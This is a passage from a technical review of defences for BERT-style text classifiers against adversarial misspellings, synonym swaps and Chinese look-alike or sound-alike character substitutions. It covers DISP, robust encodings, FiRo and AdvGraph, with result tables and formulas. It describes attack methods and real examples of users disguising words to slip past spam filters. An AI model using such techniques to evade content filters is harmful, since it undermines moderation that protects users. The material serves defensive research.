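| None | 92.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 63.5 | – |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 51% |
| Retraining, fixed examples | 91.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 53% |
| Retraining, new examples | 91.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 77.9 | 50% |
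| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 60% |
| Spelling corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 | 75% |

DISP restored 60% of the lost accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Its advantage over the spelling corrector came entirely from word-level attacks, where it averaged 77.8% to the corrector's 65.0%. The corrector, a simpler tool, did better against the three character-level attacks, averaging 87.0% to DISP's 82.9%. Running the corrector before DISP gave the best result for every type of attack.

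Retraining also looks far better here than it did for Pruthi and colleagues, who recovered only 3% of the loss by retraining on failures. The static test probably explains much of the difference, since Si and colleagues found that replayed attacks make any retrained model look more robust than it is. DISP keeps the original BERT, so its results aren't inflated in this way, and the comparison may understate its advantage over retraining.

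Zhou and colleagues report that DISP improved on the best single baseline by 2.51% on SST-2 and 5.10% on IMDb. These are relative gains. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 2.0 on SST-2 (from 78.85% to 80.83%) and by 4.5 on IMDb.

DISP also worked almost as well when trained on a different dataset. With a discriminator and estimator trained on IMDb, it kept BERT's accuracy on the attacked SST-2 reviews at 80.1%, less than a percentage point below the version trained on SST-2. Both datasets consist of film reviews, so this is a mild test of transfer.

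### Long reviews and acceptability judgements

IMDb reviews average 262 words, compared with 19 for SST-2 sentences, and the attacks did much less damage to them.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Average attacked (%) | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 85.7 | – |
| Spelling corrector | 91.9 | 87.8 | 25% |
| Retraining, fixed examples | 93.9 | 87.5 | 21% |
| Retraining, new examples | 90.0 | 88.6 | 33% |
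| DISP | 93.8 | 93.1 | 86% |
| Spelling corrector, then DISP | 94.0 | 90.9 | 61% |

The spelling corrector did badly because long reviews contain many names and unusual words. Only 2.7% of the words it changed were ones the attack had altered. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor result of the combined system to this overcorrection. That explanation is incomplete, because overcorrection should do similar harm in all five tests. The combined system fell about five points behind DISP against deletions and random words, but roughly matched it against insertions, swaps and similar words.

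A third test used CoLA, a collection of sentences that the classifier must label as acceptable or unacceptable English. The attacks cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%, recovering 59% of the lost accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret because the attacks can change the correct answer. A sentence with a random word in the middle is often unacceptable English, so BERT's changed label may have been correct.

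### Missed words and wrong replacements

On SST-2, accuracy with DISP was still 11.5 points below BERT's clean accuracy. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues replaced each word the discriminator flagged with the original word instead of the estimator's guess. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. Correct words flagged by mistake stay unchanged in this test, so the remaining gap of 8.0 points to clean accuracy is due to altered words that the discriminator missed. The other 3.5 points are due to poor replacements, including replacements of words that had not been altered.

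The same subtraction for each type of attack gives a more detailed picture. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Attack | Altered words flagged (%) | Flags that were correct (%) | Lost to missed words | Lost to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 88.7 | 97.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Deletion | 87.6 | 90.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Swap | 86.8 | 95.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Random word | 65.0 | 84.1 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
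| Similar word | 55.2 | 48.3 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| Average | 76.7 | 83.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Against word-level attacks, nearly all the remaining loss came from missed words. The discriminator overlooked almost half of the substituted words, because a similar word often fits the sentence well, and more than half of the words it flagged were ones the attack had not changed. Against misspellings, detection was much better, and about half of the loss came from replacement. A method could reduce that half by using the letters of the misspelled word, which the blank hides. The spelling corrector uses those letters, and it can also fix words that the discriminator would have missed. With the corrector run first, DISP reached 91.3% against insertions, compared with 87.7% for DISP with perfect replacements.

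In the review "Mr. Tsai is a very orignal artist", the estimator wrongly replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", but BERT correctly labelled the repaired review positive, as expected from the assumption about similar meanings. In "Old-form moviemaking at its bet", it used the neighbouring words "at its" to recover "best" exactly.

The estimator did worse with "My reaction in a word: disapponitment." The neighbouring words don't indicate the reviewer's opinion, so the estimator chose "that" as the replacement, and BERT labelled the negative review positive. Most spelling correctors would have fixed this word easily, since the attack only swapped two letters in a long, distinctive word.

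The last example, "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", has three misspellings, which DISP changed to "painfully", "silly" and "one". "Silly" is close to "funny" in meaning but much less complimentary, and "a painfully silly ode to one behavior" got a negative label, although the original was positive. Each altered word was part of the context for predicting the next, so several edits close together made the estimator's task harder. BERT's accuracy fell as the number of altered words rose, with or without a defence, though the corrector followed by DISP remained the best option.

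### Why so few flags restored so much on IMDb

The discriminator flagged only 42% of the altered words in IMDb reviews, yet DISP restored 86% of the lost accuracy. A rough calculation shows how odd this is. Suppose each text contains one altered word. If the discriminator flags it and the repair is perfect, accuracy returns to its clean level. Otherwise, accuracy stays at its attacked level. For SST-2 this predicts

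0.767 × 92.3% + 0.233 × 63.5% = 85.6%,

close to the 84.3% measured with perfect replacements. For IMDb it predicts 89.3%, but DISP reached 93.1% with imperfect ones. The discrepancy is largest for similar words, where the discriminator flagged 21% of the alterations and DISP restored 90% of the loss.

One possible explanation is that the 42% is an average over all the reviews, including those where the alteration didn't change BERT's answer. The attacks lowered accuracy by less than nine points, so BERT still classified most of the altered reviews correctly, and missing a change in those did not lower accuracy. An altered "wonderful" may be more harmful and easier to notice than an altered "during". Both figures could be right if the discriminator caught most of the alterations that changed BERT's answer and few of the rest.

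DISP may also have undone attacks without finding the altered words. In the similar-word test, four out of five words it flagged had not been altered by the attack, and DISP replaced those words too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *RTD-Guard* that attacks often push a text only just past the boundary between two labels, in which case an almost arbitrary change may push it back. A third possibility is that the IMDb reviews each contained several altered words, and repairing some of them was enough to undo the attack.

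A control experiment could separate these explanations. Experimenters would first measure what share of the alterations the discriminator flagged in only those reviews where the attack had changed BERT's answer. They would then leave the altered words in place and have the estimator replace the same number of other words, chosen at random. If accuracy recovered almost as much, the discriminator's choices would have contributed little. If it stayed low, the discriminator must have flagged the alterations that mattered. Zhou and colleagues report neither measurement, and inserted the true words only on SST-2.

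*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) shows that DISP can restore the correct label without recovering the original words. In one example, an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier switched to negative with only 56% confidence. DISP replaced "a" with "the" and "impertinent" with "little", producing "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled positive with 79% confidence.

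### Stronger word-level attacks

Later researchers tested DISP against attacks that search for harmful synonyms and can replace several words. Mozes and colleagues used it to defend RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, against PWWS and a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and modifies its most successful altered texts. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) tested it on BERT against TextFooler. The data included MR, another collection of short film reviews, and MNLI, a natural language inference task. "Clean" here is the accuracy of the undefended model.

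| Data and attack | Tested by | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Attacked, with DISP (%) | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, genetic | Mozes and colleagues | 94.9 | 40.8 | 60.1 | 36% |
| SST-2, PWWS | Mozes and colleagues | 94.9 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 36% |
| IMDb, genetic | Mozes and colleagues | 93.4 | 47.7 | 74.1 | 58% |
| IMDb, PWWS | Mozes and colleagues | 93.4 | 41.0 | 68.7 | 53% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | Bao and colleagues | 93.1 | 39.8 | 70.4 | 57% |
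| IMDb, TextFooler | Bao and colleagues | 92.4 | 12.4 | 82.0 | 87% |
| MR, TextFooler | Bao and colleagues | 86.2 | 16.9 | 42.2 | 37% |
| MNLI, TextFooler | Bao and colleagues | 84.0 | 11.3 | 35.1 | 33% |

DISP restored a larger share on long reviews than on short ones in both studies, so the IMDb result is not just an artefact of the original test. It did worst on MNLI, where it also lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 76.3%. One wrong word can change the answer there, as it can in paraphrase detection, where Pruthi and colleagues' neutral response lowered accuracy.

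A much simpler rule left accuracy higher than DISP did in every comparison by Mozes and colleagues. They noticed that word-level attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, so their program replaces every rare word with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that is more common than the word itself. Under the PWWS attack on SST-2, for example, accuracy was 78.2% with this rule and 71.0% with DISP. However, the rule targets only word-level attacks, and the attacks in these tests were static.

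DISP also takes a lot of computation to run. It adds two BERT models to the one that classifies the text, which triples the parameters from 110 million to 330 million. Bao and colleagues measured 38.9 milliseconds per short review with DISP and 15.7 without it.

### Detection without training on attacks

According to *RTD-Guard*, detectors trained on examples of attacks, such as DISP's discriminator, often do poorly on kinds of attack absent from their training. RTD-Guard, a 2026 system, avoids the need for such examples by reusing part of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaces words in ordinary text and another learns to spot the replacements, which is much like the task of DISP's discriminator.

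RTD-Guard uses the second network unchanged to blank out the most suspicious words. It then runs the classifier on the text with and without the blanks. Let *p* be the classifier's confidence in its original answer and *p′* its confidence in the same answer after the blanking. RTD-Guard reports an attack if (*p* − *p′*)² exceeds a set threshold. It needs only two runs of the classifier, but it does not suggest what the original words were. Its developers tested it on four word-level attacks, so its performance on misspellings is unknown.

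A corrector can detect altered words well without improving accuracy. The one by Zhu and colleagues flags words using three clues: how rare a word is, how unexpected it is in context, and how many pieces the tokeniser splits it into. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered words found with the share of flags that are correct, was between 0.77 and 0.81. Yet it did not significantly improve accuracy, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one of eight combinations of model and task. DISP's discriminator had an F1 score of about 0.80 on SST-2 and only 0.51 on IMDb, but DISP restored much of the lost accuracy on both.

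The tasks probably explain much of this contrast. "Imaginative" can replace "original" in a film review, but a number in a mathematics question can't be replaced with a similar one. The alterations also differed, since the newer test used random typos, while DISP's test selected altered texts for their effect on BERT's answer. If the selected texts lie just past the boundary between two labels, even a poor repair can restore the right label.

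## Giving words that share a misspelling the same code

Spelling correctors and DISP try to guess which word the writer meant, and an attacker benefits whenever the guess is wrong. The string "aut", for example, could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". Robust encodings, a defence that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2020, can avoid guessing by giving "at", "aunt" and "aut" the same code. The classifier receives only codes, so it cannot tell the three strings apart, and an attacker gains nothing by turning one into another. However, the classifier also cannot tell "at" from "aunt" in ordinary text.

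Let π be the function that gives each string its code, and *g* a classifier that takes codes as input. For a text *x* with words *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the whole system computes

*f*(*x*) = *g*(π(*x*₁), …, π(*x*ₙ))

A program builds π once, without any information about the task. It then converts the training texts into codes, and *g* is trained on them as usual. The same codes can therefore be used for many tasks and with any type of classifier.

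Sperduti and Moreo call the encoding context-free because the code of a word depends only on that word. Editing one word therefore never changes the code of another.

### The graph of shared misspellings

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word. The edit can insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, replace a character with any letter, or swap two neighbouring characters. The first and last characters of each word must stay the same, so "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable".

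The graph has one node for each of 100,000 common English words. An edge joins two words if the attacker can turn both into the same string. The paper's example uses the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt":

| Shared misspelling | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| aut | at, inserting "u" | aunt, deleting "n" |
| aet | at, inserting "e" | abet, deleting "b" |
| auet | aunt, replacing "n" | abet, replacing "b" |
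| abot | abet, replacing "e" | about, deleting "u" |
| aboupt | about, inserting "p" | abrupt, replacing "r" |

Each row gives one edge. "At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, but a path joins them through "abet".

The graph also links words that an edit can turn directly into each other, such as "place" and "pace". If two such words share a code, the edit has no effect, whereas a corrector would have difficulty detecting it.

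The next step divides the words into clusters and gives each cluster one code. A string outside the vocabulary takes the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it, so "aet" gets the code of "at", not that of "abet". If no vocabulary word could have produced the string, it gets a code reserved for unknown words.

The codes could be arbitrary symbols, but Jones and colleagues used the most frequent word in each cluster so that BERT could still draw on what it had learned from ordinary text. If "at" and "aunt" share a cluster, BERT receives "at" for either word. For unknown words, it receives the marker that stood for missing words during its original training.

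### Stability and fidelity

A good set of clusters has to balance stability, which means that the attacker can't change a word's code, against the conflicting goal of fidelity, which means that different words keep different codes so that the classifier still has the information it needs.

Let *B*(*w*) be the set of strings into which the attacker can turn the word *w*, including *w* itself. Let *B*π(*w*) be the set of codes that those strings receive, and ρ(*w*) the word's share of all word occurrences in a large collection of text. The stability of a clustering *C* is

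Stab(*C*) = − sum over words *w* of ρ(*w*) · |*B*π(*w*)|

where |*B*π(*w*)| is the number of codes in the set. The highest possible value is −1, when every word has exactly one reachable code.

To measure fidelity, Jones and colleagues represent each word *w* by a vector *v*(*w*) with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ for a cluster is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is then

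Fid(*C*) = − sum over words *w* of ρ(*w*) · ‖*v*(*w*) − μ(*w*)‖²

where μ(*w*) is the vector of the cluster that contains *w*. The weighting reflects how a classifier learns. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly all the training examples with that code contain "at", so the classifier treats the code much like "at" and makes most of its extra mistakes on the rare sentences with "abet".

Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, a common one with vector (1, 0) and frequency 0.9, and a rare one with vector (0, 1) and frequency 0.1. If they share a cluster, μ is (0.9, 0.1), and its squared distance is 0.02 from the common word's vector and 1.62 from the rare word's. The fidelity term is therefore 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If both frequencies are 0.5, each squared distance is 0.5 and the fidelity term is 0.5.

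Merging two single words with frequencies *a* and *b* incurs a penalty of 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). This penalty is between one and two times the frequency of the rarer word, so it is large only when both words are common.

### Two ways to form the clusters

The first method is designed only for stability. It puts two words in the same cluster whenever a path in the graph joins them, so each cluster is a connected component. No edge leads out of a component, so an attacker can't move a vocabulary word from one code to another. But long chains can join barely related words. In the example, all five words get the same code because of the links through "abet", a rare word.

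The second method, agglomerative clustering, balances the two goals by maximising

Φ(*C*) = γ · Fid(*C*) + (1 − γ) · Stab(*C*)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only stability affects Φ and words are grouped by connected component, while at 1 every word keeps its own code. A higher value of Φ is better because both terms are penalties with a minus sign, although the paper says "minimize" in several places.

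To see the effect of γ, suppose the five words have frequencies of 0.60 for "at", 0.30 for "about", 0.06 for "aunt", 0.03 for "abrupt" and 0.01 for "abet". These numbers are invented. The table compares three clusterings with γ at 0.3.

| Clusters | Words with more than one reachable code | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | None | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| {at, aunt, abet} and {about, abrupt} | abet (2) | −1.01 | −0.18 | −0.76 |
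| Each word separate | aunt (2), abrupt (2), abet (4) | −1.12 | 0 | −0.78 |

The middle option scores best. Separating "at" from "about" avoids most of the loss of fidelity, and it reduces stability only because an attacker can move "abet" to the other cluster by writing "abot".

The program finds clusters greedily:

1. Put every word in its own cluster.
2. For every pair of clusters with an edge between them, calculate Φ as it would be after merging the pair.
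3. Make the merge that raises Φ most, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when no merge raises Φ.

The program never undoes a merge, so it may not find the best possible clustering. It also never joins words from different connected components, so the code Jones and colleagues published starts from those components and splits the work between parallel jobs.

They set γ to 0.3 because that gave the highest robust accuracy on development data from SST-2. Suppose a word *w* and a more common neighbour are both still in clusters of their own, and some misspelling of *w* takes the neighbour's code. Merging them lowers fidelity by less than 2ρ(*w*) and raises stability by at least ρ(*w*). The merge therefore always improves the weighted sum of the two if 2γ is no more than 1 − γ, that is, if γ is at most one third. At 0.3, such pairs are worth merging even when both words are common. The clusters that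 stay apart are mostly those, like "at" and "about", whose only connection is through rare words.

As γ increased from 0 in the SST-2 experiments, clean accuracy rose and the gap between clean and robust accuracy widened. Robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

### Why the robust accuracy is exact

For most defences, nobody can calculate robust accuracy against edits in every word, because an average SST-2 sentence has around 10^97 allowed versions. With robust encodings, nearly all of those versions produce the same few inputs to the classifier. Each word's allowed spellings map to a small set of codes, and multiplying the sizes of these sets gives the number of possible inputs. If 17 words in a 20-word sentence have one possible code each and the other three have two, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. The program runs the classifier on all eight, and the sentence counts as correct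 only if every answer is right.

Jones and colleagues counted the different encoded inputs that permitted attacks could produce for each test example. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 sentences had only one, so no permitted attack could affect them. The figure was lowest, at 25%, for RTE, an inference task with longer texts, but most RTE examples still had fewer than nine. Only 0.009% of all test examples had more than 10,000, and they counted those as failures without testing them.

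This check requires each word's code to be independent of the neighbouring words. Otherwise, the program could not list the possibilities one word at a time.

The method also gives exact results for an attacker who can alter only a few words. In each of the six tasks, changing four words did as much damage as changing all of them.

### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested the codes on six of the nine GLUE tasks, with BERT as the classifier. They left out two tasks that GLUE scores by correlation, and one on which most systems do no better than giving the same answer every time. The six that remain are:

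- SST-2, the sentiment of film reviews
- MRPC, whether two news sentences have the same meaning
- QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning
- MNLI, whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another
- QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question
- RTE, whether one text implies another

They compared the codes with three systems: BERT with no defence, BERT trained on four additional random misspellings of each example, and BERT behind Pruthi and colleagues' spelling corrector with the neutral response. Trying every attack on these systems is impossible, so they used a beam search, which goes through the text word by word and keeps the five most damaging versions found so far. To save time, it tries only deletions in longer words and at most four random edits in short ones.

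The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent. The restored share uses the exact figure where there is one.

| System | Clean | Under beam search | Exact robust accuracy | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – | – |
| Data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | – | 7% |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | – | 36% |
| Codes, connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 80% |
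| Codes, agglomerative | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 81% |

The agglomerative codes restored more than twice as much accuracy as the spelling corrector. The true difference is probably larger, because the codes' 71.3% holds against every permitted edit, while the corrector's 35.3% is an upper bound from a limited beam search. The beam search came within 2.1 points of the exact figure for the codes, but the gap could easily be larger for the other systems, where far more distinct inputs are possible.

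The codes lower clean accuracy by 10.1 points. If mistakes on attacked and ordinary texts matter equally, the codes beat undefended BERT only when attackers have altered more than about one text in seven. They beat the spelling corrector once about one text in eighteen is altered, a lower threshold because the corrector also lost eight points on clean text. The corrector's vocabulary has only 10,000 words, which seems to matter more on these tasks than on film reviews alone. On RTE, its clean accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 71.1% for BERT.

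Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained similar results in 2024, when they trained a BERT model on the agglomerative codes for SST-2. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, and an attack that followed similar rules succeeded on only 0.96% of the sentences the system had classified correctly. Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker broke the rules.

### Which tasks lose the most

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives percentages for the agglomerative codes, with the clean loss in percentage points.

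| Task | BERT, clean | Codes, clean | Clean loss | BERT, beam search | Codes, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 83.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 85.0 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 76.6 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 49.8 |

MNLI, QNLI and RTE lost the most clean accuracy. RTE also shows how the restored share can mislead. The codes recovered 69% of the accuracy lost to the attack, but this brought accuracy only to 49.8%, about what a program would score by always giving the same one of RTE's two possible answers. The gain looks large because the attack had pushed BERT far below that level.

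Accuracy probably drops on MNLI and RTE because one word can decide whether a text supports or contradicts another. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test by changing one word or short phrase in a sentence. For example, they changed "holding a saxophone" to "holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the original. One network's accuracy fell from 87.9% on a standard test to 65.6% on theirs, although people found the new test easier.

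The models tended to do worse when two contradictory words were closer in the embedding space. One network that kept its word embeddings fixed was right 46.2% of the time when the similarity between the embeddings was 0.5 to 0.6 (the maximum is 1), but only 20.2% of the time when it was 0.9 to 1.0. Giving two words the same code is the extreme case, because the classifier then receives identical inputs for both. This evidence is indirect, because the models that Glockner and colleagues tested are older than BERT and the word pairs were close in meaning, not in spelling.

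The paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, lost the least, although they also depend on comparing two texts. The encoding changes a word in the same way in both texts, so words that matched before still match. If BERT relies heavily on how many words the two texts share, the encoding preserves much of the information it uses, but Jones and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In inference tasks, the definition of an attack also allows edits that may change the correct answer. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which the first sentence says Tom testified against John and the second says Tom refused to turn on his friend. These contradict each other, but changing "Tom" to "Tim" in the second sentence leaves no clear contradiction. Robust accuracy still requires the original answer, so a classifier that changed its answer would be marked wrong, while one that gave both names the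 same code could be marked right. High robust accuracy on such tasks may partly come from ignoring differences that matter.

### Scrambled inner letters

Jones and colleagues also built codes for a different attack, one that can rearrange the inner letters of every word freely. Each word's code depends only on its first letter, its last letter and the set of letters in between, which is the same information that the semi-character recogniser uses. "Perturbation" and "peabrruottin" therefore get the same code.

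No permitted scrambling can change a word's code, even if the word is outside the vocabulary. Clean, attacked and robust accuracy are therefore identical, averaging 81.4% over the six tasks. Undefended BERT fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under a beam search that tried five random letter orders for each word. The codes restored 93% of the accuracy lost to the attack but lowered accuracy on clean text by 4.8 points.

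This version loses less information partly because its clusters are so small. In Sperduti and Moreo's count of British English, the 1,372 words that collide with another word form 681 groups, so nearly all the groups are pairs. Long chains can't form either, because if two words each have the same inner letters as a third, they also match each other. With one-edit misspellings, two words can each share a misspelling with a third without sharing one with each other, so chains can put words like "at" and "about" in the same component.

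These codes lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2% on SST-2 and from 84.3% to 75.9% on MNLI. So few words share a code that collisions between vocabulary words probably don't explain all of the MNLI loss. The loss may also come from giving all words outside the vocabulary a single code, which would make different rare names look the same.

### Adding context to recover the meaning

Nguyen and Chen show how much the one-edit codes can change a sentence. In a report that a television quiz host was recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles, the agglomerative codes turned "host" into "heart", "minor" into "mother" and "Los" into "less". "Host" and "heart" share no one-edit misspelling, but "host" and "hurt" share "hort", and "heart" and "hurt" share "hert". Such a chain may have put "host" and "heart" in the same cluster.

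To measure this effect, Nguyen and Chen introduced up to ten misspellings into texts from GLUE and compared the processed versions with the originals. With the codes, 67.8% of the words matched, against 86.3% for a spelling corrector that replaced words it did not know with an "unknown" marker. But the codes were more consistent, scoring 0.931 to the corrector's 0.811 on a scale where 1 means that every misspelled version of a text comes out the same.

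Codes harm a classifier trained on them less than the share of matching words suggests. If "heart" always stands in for "host", the classifier can learn what that code usually means in its task. But a classifier trained on ordinary text would take "heart" literally and misread the sentence, so using these codes requires retraining it.

FiRo, the system that Nguyen and Chen propose, keeps the idea of small clusters but uses context to pick one word from each. For every input word, it lists the vocabulary words within one edit, always fewer than 100. It represents each word much as the semi-character recogniser does. If *h*ᵢ is this representation for the *i*-th word, FiRo combines it with those of the words on either side:

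λ*h*ᵢ + ½(1 − λ)(*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *h*ᵢ₊₁)

Training sets the weight λ. FiRo compares the result with the embedding of each candidate and outputs the best match. FiRo uses only one word of context on each side, so a misspelling can affect the choice for at most three words.

FiRo matched the original word 91.0% of the time and scored 0.962 for consistency. Nguyen and Chen tested both methods on the same six GLUE tasks, with up to seven altered words per text. In static attacks, FiRo had the higher average accuracy. In adaptive attacks, with BERT trained on each method's output, FiRo did better when up to three words were altered, and the codes did better when more were. Context therefore helps when most of the surrounding words are intact, but it gives the attacker more ways to influence the result. FiRo's figures come from a beam search and are upper bounds, whereas Jones and colleagues could check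 every possible input.

### Codes for synonyms

The same approach can work against word-level attacks if the clusters contain synonyms. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) assigns codes by going through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code, it gets the code of its nearest synonym that has one. If none of its synonyms has a code, the word itself becomes a new code. Any of its synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one. Each word can have at most ten synonyms, which must lie within a set distance of it in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to keep opposites such as "good" and "bad" apart.

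Wang and colleagues report that giving synonyms the same code defended several types of classifier, including BERT, against three synonym attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The small loss makes sense, because a film review usually keeps its label when "film" and "movie" become the same word. Words that share a misspelling, such as "host" and "hurt", don't have similar meanings.

An attacker can swap some synonyms despite the synonym codes, because two synonyms can end up with different codes if each had already taken its code from another word. Jones and colleagues say that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but they tested it only on misspellings and scrambled letters. Their misspelling graph has no edge between "film" and "movie", so any protection against that swap would be accidental.

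## Representing look-alike and sound-alike characters in a graph

The defences described so far mostly deal with words made of letters. Chinese has no letters to swap or delete and no spaces between words, and each character usually has its own meaning. People trying to get past a filter therefore replace whole characters with others that look or sound similar. *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 智障 ("idiot"), which users disguise as 智樟. Users also write 菠菜 ("spinach") for 博彩 ("gambling"), because both sound like "bo cai".

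Chinese versions of BERT usually treat each character as one token, so a disguised word reaches the model as intact tokens with the wrong meaning, like "weak" for "week", rather than breaking into odd fragments as "doctro" does. Attackers also have many replacements to choose from, because Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, only about 3,500 of them in common use. Li, Du and colleagues argue that retraining and spelling correction usually work only against known disguises, while users keep inventing new ones.

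### Linking characters by sound and shape

The AdvGraph defence starts from a graph of about 3,000 common characters. An edge joins two characters if one could replace the other.

To find sound-alike characters, a program converts each character to pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. It links two characters if their pinyin is identical or if deleting one letter from one spelling gives the other. This covers "shan" and "san", or "ying" and "yin", which speakers of some dialects confuse. It doesn't cover "nan" and "lan", which are also commonly confused, because one letter is replaced, not deleted. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later added a separate rule for "n" and "l".

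For shape, the program draws each character as an image of 24 × 24 pixels, and a small network *h* converts the image into a vector. The network learns from 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each with a character *x*, a similar one *x*⁺ and a dissimilar one *x*⁻. The loss for one triplet is

max(0, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁺)‖² − ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁻)‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the squared distance to the dissimilar character exceeds the squared distance to the similar one by at least the margin α. If α is 0.5, squared distances of 0.4 to the similar character and 1.0 to the dissimilar one give no loss, while 0.4 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.2. After training, the program links each character to the ten whose vectors are most similar to its own.

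A method called node2vec then turns the graph into embeddings. It samples a neighbourhood *N*(*x*) for each character by moving along the edges, and chooses the vectors *f*(*x*) that maximise

sum over *x* of [ sum over *z* in *N*(*x*) of log *p*(*z* | *f*(*x*)) ]

where *p*(*z* | *f*(*x*)) is the probability of finding *z* near *x*, as predicted from the vector of *x*. Characters with similar neighbourhoods therefore get similar vectors. Some of the sampling stays close to the starting character, and some moves farther away.

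The more distant samples help with disguises that the edges miss. Spammers often replace 微, the first character of WeChat's Chinese name, with 崴, but the graph has no edge between the two. They are probably connected through 威, which sounds like 微 (both are "wei") and forms the lower part of 崴. This two-step path can give 微 and 崴 similar vectors.

### Evidence instead of a correction

AdvGraph keeps 崴 in the text rather than replacing it with 微. One network processes the text's ordinary embeddings, which reflect how people use each character, and a second network processes the graph embeddings. A final layer computes a score for each label from the two concatenated outputs. The classifier receives both the character as written and evidence of what it may stand for, and uses the training labels to learn when that evidence matters.

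Unlike DISP, AdvGraph doesn't have to choose a single replacement. It also keeps similar characters distinct in ordinary text, which robust encodings do not. But every substitution still changes the classifier's input, so nobody can calculate AdvGraph's exact robust accuracy the way Jones and colleagues did for their encodings.

### Disguises by users and by an attack program

Li, Du and colleagues tested AdvGraph on spam comments from the shopping site Taobao and short film reviews from the website Douban. They used two small classifiers, TextCNN (a network that detects short patterns in text) and a BiLSTM. For comparison, they tested the same classifiers on text that had first gone through a spelling corrector.

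The first experiment used 1,000 spam advertisements and 1,000 unfavourable film comments that users themselves had disguised. In the second, the attack program TextBugger computed new substitutions against each whole system, with access to its confidence scores. It could make at most four changes in texts with an average length of about 40. The last column below is an estimate calculated from clean accuracy and attack success. All figures are percentages.

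| Task and model | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on users' disguises | Success of adaptive attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, TextCNN | None | 92.8 | 63.0 | 76.9 | 21.4 |
| | Spelling corrector | 92.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 21.8 |
| | AdvGraph | 92.8 | 91.6 | 42.1 | 53.7 |
| Spam, BiLSTM | None | 89.3 | 61.8 | 75.7 | 21.7 |
| | Spelling corrector | 88.6 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 23.2 |
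| | AdvGraph | 91.4 | 89.8 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| Reviews, TextCNN | None | 87.4 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 26.0 |
| | Spelling corrector | 86.4 | 73.4 | 67.3 | 28.3 |
| | AdvGraph | 87.2 | 85.7 | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | None | 85.1 | 62.2 | 75.9 | 20.5 |
| | Spelling corrector | 84.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 24.0 |
| | AdvGraph | 86.4 | 83.9 | 40.3 | 51.6 |

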